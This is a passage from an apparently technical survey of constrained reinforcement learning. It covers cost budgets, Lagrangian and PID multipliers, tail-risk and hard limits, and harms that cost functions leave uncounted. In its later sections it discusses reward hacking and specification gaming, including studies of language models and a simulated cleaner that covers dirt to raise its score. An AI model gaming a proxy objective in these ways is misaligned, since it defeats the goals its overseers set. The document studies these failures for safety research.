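On the six velocity tasks, none of the 48 constrained results has a cost above 30, and 41 have costs below 20. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% relative to PPO on these tasks but lost 45% of the reward. The average cost fell from about 743 to about 13, roughly half the limit. In their table, a Lagrangian variant has a cost of 60 on Humanoid, one of the exceptions to their statement that every safe algorithm stayed within the limit on these tasks.

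The HalfCheetah task, in which a simulated two-legged animal runs forward, suggests why these optimized policies left so much of their constraints' allowance unused. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page specifies that a run lasts 1,000 steps and that the reward at each step is the animal's forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort. A policy's total reward divided by 1,000 is therefore a lower bound on its average speed. In OmniSafe's results, PPO earned 6,922, so it averaged at least 6.9 m/s, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,946, so it averaged at least 2.9 m/s. Safety-Gymnasium sets the speed limit for this robot at 3.21 m/s.

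If the constrained robot used its full allowance by running at PPO's speed for 25 steps and at exactly the speed limit for the rest, those 25 steps would add about 93 to its reward, or 3%. That is well below the standard deviation of 306 between evaluations. The gain would probably be even smaller in practice, since the robot cannot change speed instantly. Training is unlikely to find and keep such a small gain, so the low costs are only weak evidence against the theorem.

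PPO-Lagrangian's policy stayed far from the budget boundary but close to the state boundary. Its cost of 3.4 left 86% of the budget unused because it almost never exceeded the speed limit. Its average speed was still at least 92% of that limit, as one would expect when the reward is speed. Most of the 45% loss of reward came from slowing down. On HalfCheetah, a robot that never exceeds the limit can earn at most 46% of PPO's reward, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 43%.

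*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) reports very different results for similar robots trained with a different cost function. In six of its eight tasks, the cost grew with the robot's speed instead of counting the steps above a threshold, so every extra unit of budget let the robot run a little faster. The limit in these tasks was half the speed that an unconstrained PPO policy reached. In the other two, the robot circled near a boundary. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO finished within 5% of the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions were on the speed-limited Humanoid, with costs of 18.9 and 15.8 under a limit of 20.1.

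The codebases and training lengths also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the results fit what we would expect from the Lagrange multiplier. Policies use the full cost budget when the last unit of allowed cost adds a useful amount of reward and the algorithm can learn the task. When either condition fails, the final cost can take almost any value.

### Why Lagrangian training oscillates

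In the two-route example, the multiplier cycled because the two routes scored equally at its correct value. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies delay as a more general cause. The usual rule adds $K_I$ times the current excess at each update, where $K_I$ is the step size, so the multiplier is a running total of past excesses and responds late to changes in the excess. Engineers call this integral control.

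Suppose the limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.01, and the multiplier starts at zero. As the policy learns to earn reward, its cost rises to 35, then 45, then falls back to 35 and 25. The multiplier goes to 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The penalty is at its highest when the cost returns to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down. If the cost then goes to 15, 5, 15 and 25, the multiplier falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The cost is now back at the limit with no penalty, so it rises above the limit again as the policy pursues reward.

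The multiplier thus lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in training and, for a simplified version of the problem, derived it from the equation

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0$$

Here $x$ is the policy's parameters, $g$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the constraint, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $K_I$. The equation describes an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The matrix $A$ supplies the friction, and with too little friction the system swings back and forth before it settles.

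Their remedy is to compute the multiplier from three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial,\ 0\big)$$

The proportional term uses the current excess, $\Delta = J_c - d$. The integral term uses the running total $I$, as before. The derivative term uses $\partial$, the increase in cost since the last update, and is zero when cost is falling. Together, the three terms form a PID controller, which is also used to control many thermostats and motors.

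With $K_P$ at 0.02 and the derivative term switched off, the same first four costs give multipliers of 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The multiplier peaks when the cost peaks and is already falling by the time the cost gets back to the limit, so the penalty is weaker at the crossing. In real training, the stronger early penalty would also keep the cost from rising so far. In the oscillator equation, the proportional term replaces $A$ with $A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$, where $\beta$ corresponds to $K_P$. The added part can only increase the friction.

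With the usual update rule for the multiplier, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. On DoggoButton1, proportional control damped the oscillations at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but lowered reward because the penalty jumped between extremes. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the rise of the cost toward the limit from below. That rise is useful evidence of optimization pressure because this multiplier never rewards extra cost. Stooke and colleagues attribute the rise to learning for reward.

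PID control does not change the cost target. The integral term stops changing only when the cost equals the limit or the multiplier reaches zero, so if the constraint is active, a damped policy still tends to settle at the limit, with no safety margin. Damping reduces the time training spends above the limit, and Ji and colleagues found that PID-Lagrangian entered their "strongly unsafe" range less often during training than PPO-Lagrangian. PID-Lagrangian had no such advantage in final cost, which exceeded 30 in 12 of 40 results, compared with 10 for PPO-Lagrangian.

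Hazra and colleagues reported in 2025 that instability near the limit remains a problem, and not only for methods with a multiplier. Some algorithms apply a penalty that is zero below the limit and rises in a straight line above it. A policy just under the limit then feels no penalty, and one just over it feels the full force. Their method, IP3O, smooths this corner with a function of the excess $x$:

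$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & x < 0\end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope is 1 at the limit and gradually falls to zero below it, so the policy has some incentive to stay below the limit. If $\eta$ is the penalty's weight and $\lambda^*$ is the ordinary multiplier, this incentive balances the incentive to gain reward at roughly $\alpha \ln(\eta/\lambda^*)$ below the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta$ ten times $\lambda^*$, the margin is just over one unit of cost.

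IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the velocity tasks and on a second suite called Bullet Safety Gym. On the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, where Hazra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, its policies often exceeded the cost limit. Hazra and colleagues attribute the baselines' failures to oscillation of the training objective near the boundary. This is plausible, but their follow-up experiments vary $\alpha$ and the cost limit, so they do not isolate oscillation as the cause.

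### Moving the limit

A stronger test of budget use is to change the limit and see whether the cost changes with it. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, did this with a simulated robot hand that had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. They defined a cylinder around the straight line from the hand's starting point to the ball, and each step outside it added 0.01 to the cost. They then trained the hand with CPO under limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, which correspond to at least 10, 25 and 50 violations per run. The cost settled at each limit and stayed there for most of training.

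This shows that the limit determines the cost, but the reason is less clear. The hand began training with many violations, and CPO reduced them. Once the estimated cost is within the limit, the constraint no longer requires CPO to reduce it, so the cost could stop falling there even if violations didn't increase reward. A cost that rises to the limit from below, as on DoggoButton1, is better evidence that optimizing for reward raises it. In the hand experiment, a looser limit let the policy learn from fewer samples, so allowing more violations helped somewhat during training.

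Jain and colleagues also adjusted the constraint to suit the task. They extended the cylinder by a tenth of its length at each end because the hand did not learn to grasp the ball when the cylinder had its original length. They ran everything in simulation and left tests on a physical hand to future work.

### What an average cost leaves out

Even an average cost close to 25 can be misleading, because published averages usually combine several trained policies. On PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports an average cost of 25.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, with a standard deviation of 35.0. Since cost can't be negative, no evaluation can be more than 25.8 below the average, so at least one must have had a cost above 60 to produce that standard deviation. Some policies may have stayed well below the limit while others greatly exceeded it. CPO and PID-Lagrangian had standard deviations of 7.8 on the same task,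 so their averages describe typical behavior much better.

A cost can also equal the limit because of how the algorithm ends runs. OmniSafe includes a version of PPO that ends a run as soon as its total cost reaches the limit. On five of the eight navigation tasks, that version finished with a cost of exactly 25.00, the limit, and a standard deviation of zero, because every run reached the limit and ended there.

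The timing of the costs matters too. A robot that clips the edge of the painted circle for one step on 25 separate occasions has the same total as one that drives through the middle for 25 steps in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. The first robot would score 1 and the second 25. This measure adds information that the total leaves out, but it still doesn't record where the robot was.

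Researchers publish distributions of cost more often than records of position. OmniSafe's *Case Study* page plots the costs of runs from throughout training for several algorithms on four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's costs had larger extremes than PID-Lagrangian's, which is consistent with the account of oscillation. But the plots pool early and late training, and they omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may include the most dangerous runs.

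The main results from Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe are total rewards and costs. Plots of the robots' paths, or maps of where they spent their time, are very hard to find. The HalfCheetah estimate works only because that robot's speed can be inferred from its reward, and nothing similar is possible for a robot moving among hazard circles. The simulator already computes the robot's distance to each hazard to assign the cost, so researchers could save that distance at every step to find out whether a policy skims the edges of the circles or cuts straight across them.

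## How average, tail-risk and hard limits change where a policy settles

A limit on expected cost allows a robot's safe runs to offset its dangerous ones. In the painted room, a steady policy that spends 25 steps inside the circle on every run meets a limit of 25. So does an erratic policy that spends 250 steps inside on one run in ten and none on the rest, because its average is also 25. To rule out the erratic policy, a designer needs a different kind of limit.

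### Four stricter limits

Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. A chance constraint limits how often that total may exceed $d$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the definition, here without discounting:

$$\Pr(C \le d) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The designer picks $\delta$, the acceptable probability of a violation. At $\delta = 0.05$ the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. At $\delta = 0.1$ both pass. The erratic policy would still pass if its bad runs had a cost of 1,000 instead of 250, because the constraint depends only on how often bad runs occur.

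A tail-risk limit also depends on how bad they are. It usually applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it through the quantile function $F^{-1}$, where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs stay at or below:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du \le d$$

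With $\alpha = 0.1$, the steady policy has a CVaR of 25 and the erratic one has a CVaR of 250.

An almost-sure limit requires $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, again with discounting. The steady policy satisfies this limit. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to satisfy this kind of limit by adding the unspent budget to the state, so the policy can act differently after 24 unsafe steps than after three.

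A state-wise limit drops the total and forbids unsafe states altogether:

$$\Pr(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t) = 1$$

Both policies violate this limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from a closely related limit on the cost of each step.

The two routes to the shelf show how each limit changes the optimum. One has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the other has a reward of 6 and a cost of 10.

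| Limit | Runs on route A | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 8 | 25 |
| Cost above 25 on at most 10% of runs | 10% | 6.4 | 13 |
| Worst 10% of runs average at most 25 | 5% | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Every run costs at most 25 | 0% | 6 | 10 |
| No step inside the circle | 0% (robot stands still) | 0 | 0 |

Under a chance or tail-risk limit, the best policy still takes all the risk the limit allows. As long as costs are bounded, mixing in a small enough share of a higher-reward policy raises the violation probability or the tail average only slightly, so a policy below its limit could gain reward without exceeding it. These policies have as many bad runs as their limits permit, even though their average costs of 13 and 11.5 would look comfortable in a benchmark table.

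This mixing argument fails for an almost-sure limit, because even one run in a million on route A would violate the limit. The best policy leaves 15 units unused here only because the robot has two routes. If the robot could vary how far it cuts across the circle, the best policy would raise the cost toward 25 on every run.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which damage uses up the budget one unit at a time. At each step the agent can go left, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, after which neither accumulates. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times on every run. Under an expected limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About a third of its runs then exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in forty reaches 20. Both policies average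 5 units of reward, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce average reward in this example, though it puts every run exactly at the limit.

### What trained policies do under these limits

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* ran each trained policy 100 times and measured tail risk as the average cost of the ten most costly runs (CVaR). On PointGoal1, the CPO policies whose average cost of 19 met the limit had a CVaR of 139. Three algorithms that earned about nine times as much reward had higher average costs, of 47 to 52, but lower CVaRs, of 110 to 134.

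The same study then tried four stricter methods on PointGoal1:

- a gate that pursues reward only in states the algorithm predicts to be safe
- the unspent budget as part of the state
- a multiplier driven by the costliest recent runs
- a separate estimate of tail cost for each state and action

None brought the CVaR down to 25. As the penalties grew, reward fell toward zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose, so the stricter training did not remove the dangerous runs.

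The paper suggests that a policy can control its tail risk only if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton1, another navigation task, only 7% of one policy's evaluation runs were both. Reducing the number of hazard circles on PointGoal1 from eight to one cut the CVaR from 177 to 41 with about the same reward. That was still above the limit, and each setting had only one training run.

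The speed-limited robots did much better. On HalfCheetah, a method with a CVaR penalty earned a reward of 2,868 with a cost of zero. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier to limit the average cost, earned 3,255 with a CVaR of 597. The safer method therefore earned about 12% less reward, although SAC-Lagrangian's results varied enormously between training runs and the safer method trained for half as long. The CVaR penalty may not be what kept the tail within the limit, since a variant that penalized average cost did so too. Both penalties used a fixed weight chosen for the task, so the zero cost reflects that weight more than the limit of 25.

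A tail limit doesn't always reduce the reward of trained policies. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), a version of PPO with a CVaR limit got more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, with lower safety cost, in both environments tested. CVaR is never below the average, so any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets an average limit of the same value. The best policy under the average limit therefore gets at least as much reward as the best policy under the CVaR limit, which means PPO-Lagrangian must have fallen short of the best policy its limit allowed.

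Chance constraints are hard to train on directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) wanted robots to stay in a safe set for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, but found that this exact constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse. They therefore started from a stricter condition, that the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most $\delta$. This also keeps the probability of a violation at or below $\delta$, because every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step.

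This substitute can be stricter than the original constraint. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and each violation lasts five steps, it permits violations on at most one run in fifty, whereas the original permits them on one in ten. If violations last a single step, the two limits are the same.

Mestres and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the substitute on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to squat while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres off the ground. Their method violated the height limit less than PPO-Lagrangian and got very similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied considerably between tasks. The experiments did not meet some assumptions behind the paper's guarantees, including the required number of runs per update.

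### Setting the limit to zero

When costs can't be negative, their average is zero only if essentially every run has zero cost. The average, tail-risk, almost-sure and state-wise limits are therefore equivalent at $d = 0$, provided that every unsafe state has a positive cost. Only a chance constraint still permits some violations. Liu and colleagues accordingly call a limit hard when it equals the lowest possible cost.

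*GUARD* tested seven safe algorithms with a cost limit of zero and compared them with TRPO, an unconstrained algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On a navigation task with eight hazards, TRPO's four-legged Ant robot had a reward of 59.4 and a cost of 8.0. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable multiplier, cut the cost to 2.8 but also cut the reward to 35.0. CPO had a reward of 60.2 and a cost of 8.1, about the same as TRPO. With the simpler Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost from 7.5 to 2.5 and lost only 3% of the reward. None of the seven reached zero cost with either robot. These results are averages of two training runs, so small differences between algorithms mean little. The usual limit of 25 would have had no effect here, since even the unconstrained policies stayed far below it.

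In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero on six Safety Gym tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a target. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded on between 0% and 11% of runs. They weren't reliably safe either. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on one task was 54. CPO succeeded on up to 83% of runs, but its costs ranged from 5 to 42.

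Yang and colleagues attribute the low reward of the Lagrangian methods to unstable training. The usual multiplier rule probably contributes. When the cost limit is zero and costs are never negative, the multiplier can't decrease, so each violation during training permanently raises the penalty. Early mistakes can make the penalty so large that the robot barely moves. But the zero limit is unlikely to fully explain the low reward, because earlier safe methods had already failed on these pushing tasks.

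### Log barriers

A log-barrier method makes budget more expensive as a policy approaches the limit. It maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost rises to $d$. A larger $t$ makes the barrier thinner. Near the optimum, one more unit of cost adds some amount of reward $\lambda$ and increases the barrier penalty by $1/(t(d-J_c))$. The policy settles where these are equal:

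$$d - J_c = \frac{1}{t\lambda}$$

In the two-route example, $\lambda$ is 4/30, so with $t = 1$ the best policy settles 7.5 units below the limit and earns a reward of 7 instead of 8. With $t = 10$, it settles only 0.75 units below. The margin also shrinks as extra cost brings more reward, so it is thinnest where optimization pressure is strongest.

The barrier method in *GUARD* did badly. On the Ant task it earned a reward of 2.6, against 59.4 for TRPO, and still had a cost of 6.3. This is a poor test of the idea, however, because a barrier method needs policies whose cost is below the limit. When the limit $d$ is zero, the formula is undefined for any policy with zero or positive cost.

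Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, compared a log-barrier method with their own algorithm, SOOPER, under more suitable conditions. Both started from a cautious policy trained on deliberately altered dynamics. The barrier method is meant to keep every policy within the limit during training by penalizing policies that come close to it. SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost and adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost the cautious policy would incur. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

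Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the simulated tasks and outperformed the baselines, including the log-barrier method. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, where it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the limit.

SOOPER's advantage over the barrier may come partly from the fact that the pessimism keeping it away from the limit shrinks as it collects data and its model improves. A barrier with a fixed $t$ always penalizes closeness to the limit. SOOPER's convergence proof assumes that the best policy has a cost strictly below the limit, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. SOOPER therefore protects the robot during learning but doesn't guarantee any particular margin afterward.

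### When a stricter limit leaves a margin

Replacing an average limit with a stricter one usually moves the best policy to the edge of what the new limit allows. Under a chance constraint, the best policy has as many bad runs as $\delta$ permits. Under an almost-sure limit, it may use the full budget on every run, and under a state-wise limit, it may follow the edge of the hazard at zero cost. The policy keeps a safety margin only if the cost or penalty starts before the harm does. The painted room has such a margin only because the painted circle is larger than the hatch.

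Yang and colleagues built such a margin into their method. Their task requires the robot to stay more than a distance $\epsilon$ from every obstacle. A learned policy chooses intermediate targets, and a planner finds paths to them that stay at least $\epsilon'$ away, where $\epsilon'$ can be larger than $\epsilon$ to allow for sensor noise and imperfect path-following. On PointPush1, this method succeeded in 84% of runs at zero cost, while CPO succeeded in 77% at a cost of 5. On a real Franka arm pushing a box around obstacles, it succeeded in eight of ten trials and TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded in none, with neither incurring any cost. The extra distance evidently didn't prevent good performance, although much of the improvement probably came from the planner. Shrinking $\epsilon'$ could raise both reward and cost.

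*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses two distance thresholds for a similar purpose, to give the robot a learning signal before it collides with anything.

The smoothed cost that Mestres and colleagues used is weaker. In a safe state it equals

$$\frac{\delta}{T+1}\left(e^{-h(s)} - 1\right)$$

where $T+1$ is the number of steps in a run and $h$ grows with distance from the edge. This is zero at the edge and negative farther in, so staying well inside earns credit that can offset an occasional violation. If a robot is precise enough never to cross the edge, it needs no credit and can meet the limit with $h = 0$ at every step.

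## Harm that the cost function does not count

Average, tail-risk and hard limits all act on the same cost function. An unmodeled gap is a harmful outcome that the cost function doesn't register, so none of these limits constrains it. The designer can see when a policy uses its full budget, because the measured cost sits near $d$ and falls when $d$ is lowered, but the harm from an unmodeled gap can grow while the measured cost is zero.

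Suppose the painted room also has a route C, on which the robot squeezes between the circle and a wall and knocks over a vase. Only steps inside the circle count toward the cost, so route C has a reward of 9 and a cost of 0. Route A still has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and route B a reward of 6 and a cost of 10. The best policy now never uses route B, and it changes with the limit as follows.

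| Cost limit | Runs on route A | Runs on route C (vase broken) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 25 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 25% | 75% | 9.25 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 9 |

Each tightening of the limit lowers the measured cost and breaks more vases. Route C also makes safety seem to require little loss of reward. At a limit of 25, raising the limit by one unit adds only 0.025 of reward, compared with 0.13 when the robot had only routes A and B. A designer who looked only at reward and cost would therefore be satisfied with the result.

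### Why omitted attributes fall

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before the robot started work. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The robot maximizes a proxy that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

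The attributes share a limited resource. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ (a physical limit here, not a safety cost) strictly increases in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot keeps raising the proxy's value until it approaches the highest feasible one.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute $k$ ends at its floor:

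$$s_k^* = b_k$$

To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor at $s^*$. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to raise a measured attribute. The proxy would go up, so $s^*$ could not have been the end point. This holds even if the robot has no preference for a low value of the omitted attribute and does not represent it.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark, this isn't surprising and might not even be bad, since the gains elsewhere could be worth it. But a further theorem shows that optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute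 has a low enough lower bound.

The condition fails, for example, when there are two attributes, $U = s_1 + s_2$, and the limit is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. The robot can then keep trading one attribute for the other while utility stays at 10. The trade does damage only if it gets worse as it continues, either because extra units of the measured attribute are worth less or because they use up more of the resource.

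The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes. The proxy includes ad revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The table shows this example from an illustrative starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
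|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first and then hurts. The last row is the most interesting one to compare with a real training run, because a 1% gain in the proxy eliminates everything that remained of the omitted attributes. Much of the damage comes at the very end, even though the curve has no jump.

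A related result does not assume a shared resource. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that leaving terms out of a reward usually produces a hackable proxy. Both expected values are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so unless they increase in the same direction, some change to the policy will generally raise one and lower the other. The result does not show that training will find such a change.

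### Which assumptions hold for a robot

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), but reviewers questioned how well its theory applies to current real-world settings, according to the conference's meta-review. Some of the theory's assumptions fit robots better than others.

The shared resource often exists in practice. A robot has a limited number of steps per run, a finite battery and limited floor space, and steering around the vase on route C uses up steps. But if the vase stands in a corner far from any useful route, breaking it frees none of these resources, so the key step of the proof fails and the robot will break the vase only by accident.

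A vase can break only once, so the loss is limited and the theorem's conclusion of arbitrarily low utility doesn't follow. If a person stood in that gap instead, the worst possible loss would be far greater.

The assumption that policies are fully optimized is the weakest in practice. Fewer than a fifth of the constrained benchmark results ended near their cost limit, and many policies barely learned the task. A partly trained policy may still be at a stage where a better proxy score means a better outcome.

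A cost limit also departs from the model, in which the proxy keeps rising with every measured attribute. Under a limit, extra safety adds nothing to the proxy once the cost is below $d$. Optimization therefore tends to reduce counted safety until the cost reaches the limit, and to reduce uncounted safety to its minimum where it competes for resources. If the designer uses a fixed penalty instead, every unit of counted cost affects the objective, so the theorem fits better.

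Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that if the robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy would be a gain in utility. That would protect the vase even if nobody had listed it, but they concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy, which works in their model if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

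### What the benchmark cost rules leave out

Most benchmark costs are indicators, which take only the values 0 and 1. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends them because they make constraints easier to specify. The total cost is the number of unsafe steps, which a designer can understand and set a limit on, but it leaves out everything else about the event. The table draws on definitions from Ray et al. and Ji et al.

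| Rule | A step costs 1 when | What does not affect the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | the robot's speed exceeds the limit | how far it exceeds it, how fast the limbs swing |
| Wall in the Circle task | the robot is past the line | distance past the line, speed on approach |
| Pillar or vase | the robot touches it (or moves the vase) | force of the impact |
| Hazard circle in Safety Gym | the robot is inside | depth of intrusion, speed just outside |
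| Finger joint | the joint bends past 10 degrees | how far past, what the other fingers do |

Safety-Gymnasium's documented hazard cost does grow with depth, so that omission depends on the version.

Some harm goes uncounted because of how the costs are combined. Ray and colleagues use one indicator for all unsafe events in their experiments, and according to the source code of ALF, a reinforcement learning library, the total cost is likewise 1 if any component is positive. A robot that is already inside a hazard circle can therefore hit a vase in the same step without increasing the cost.

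A flat cost per step can also reward a robot for hurrying. If the robot takes 40 steps to cross the painted circle, doubling its speed reduces that to 20 steps and halves the cost. This incentive is harmless around a patch of wet paint but bad near a person.

Other omissions are deliberate. At the first constrained level, the robot can hit the vase in the Goal task and a pillar in the Push task at no cost. The Goal robot even receives 16 sensor readings for the vase, so its policy has information about where the vase is, but neither the reward nor the cost directly discourages hitting it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium doesn't cover every kind of constraint, and mention human-centered safety in particular.

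There is little evidence that policies exploit these omissions. The clearest case is the HalfCheetah policy that ran close to the speed limit, though nothing shows that this did any harm. Policies could in principle exploit the omissions involving approach speed at the Circle task's walls, depth, force, limb speed, simultaneous events and the unpenalized objects, but total rewards and costs can't show whether they do.

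An experiment with the unpenalized vase would be easy to run. Researchers could train policies under hazard limits of 50, 25 and 10 and log contacts with the vase, without using that log in training. If contacts rose as the limit tightened, the robots would be doing what the best policy does with route C.

### Learning the cost function instead

Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that writing a complete cost function requires anticipating every unsafe behavior. They instead train a model of what is unsafe from a small number of labeled examples. This can capture harms that nobody managed to put into a formula, but a learned cost also has gaps where data are missing.

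*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), which concerns policies trained inside a learned world model, gives a minimal example. A safe action has a reward and cost of 0, an unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. The unsafe event is so rare that it never appeared in the model's data, so the learned cost is 0 for both actions and the policy picks the unsafe one.

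Real-world feedback then raises the multiplier at every update, but this does not change which action scores higher. Even at a multiplier of 1,000, the unsafe action scores $1 - 1000 \times 0 = 1$ and the safe one scores 0. The designer can still see the real cost and investigate. If the real cost function also assigned the unsafe action zero cost, the multiplier would never change.

### Gradual and sudden harm in simulation

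Most experiments on this question misspecify the reward and have no separate cost. The results are still relevant, because a multiplier in effect makes the cost part of the reward.

In 2022 Pan and colleagues varied four things that affect how well an agent can optimize a misspecified reward: the size of its network, the resolution of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively past a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply, which makes it hard to extrapolate from weaker systems.

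*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts their classification of reward errors and uses several simulated tasks to cover it. In a pandemic task, the true reward penalizes infections and political cost, among other things, and the proxy leaves out political cost. This omission is the closest parallel to an unmodeled gap. In a traffic task, the proxy replaces commute time with velocity. If 19 cars on a highway slow from 30 to 25 m/s to let one car merge, the average speed is 25 m/s. If the merging car instead waits on the ramp forever, the average is 28.5 m/s, so the proxy reward is higher even though that car never finishes its commute.

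Theoretical work on language models suggests a smoother pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that steer a trained model's outputs toward a higher proxy score without retraining it. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization pressure increases. If it peaks, more pressure helps up to that "hacking threshold" and hurts beyond it, much as in the recommender example.

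These findings are compatible. A curve with a single turning point can drop gradually or steeply. Steering a finished model mostly changes how often it produces behavior already within its range, whereas a larger network or longer training can add behavior that a weaker policy couldn't carry out. If the gap on route C were so narrow that getting through required precise control, the vase would be safe until the policy became skilled enough, and then the robot might take that route on nearly every run.

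The form of the constraint also affects how often the best policy breaks vases. As an average limit falls from 40 to 0, the policy breaks them in steadily more runs. With a fixed penalty per unsafe step, it takes route A at any penalty below 0.025 and route C at any penalty above it, so a tiny increase past 0.025 takes it from breaking vases in no runs to breaking them in every run.

A falling true score is therefore evidence of a gap, but a gap can exist even if the score never falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy together with a fall in independently measured performance as a signal of overoptimization, but also warns that an exploit may be present from the start. A robot that drives through the vase from its earliest runs may never show a decline in the true score.

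Counting the missing harm helps only as far as the new cost describes it well. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner can raise its proxy score by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. The remedy adds a cost for each:

$$c_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{covers dirt at } t] + \mathbb{1}[t = T \text{ and still carries undelivered dirt}]$$

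Training subtracts a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of this cost from the reward. Covering dirt for 50 steps lowers the reward by $50\lambda$, while carrying it to the final step $T$ lowers it by only $\lambda$, so on the formula alone the penalty favors carrying dirt over covering it. The method also relies on demonstrations. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its performance on the true objective fell back toward that of the unconstrained agent, so the penalties alone apparently weren't enough to keep it cleaning properly.

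## Policies trained with a safety filter in the loop

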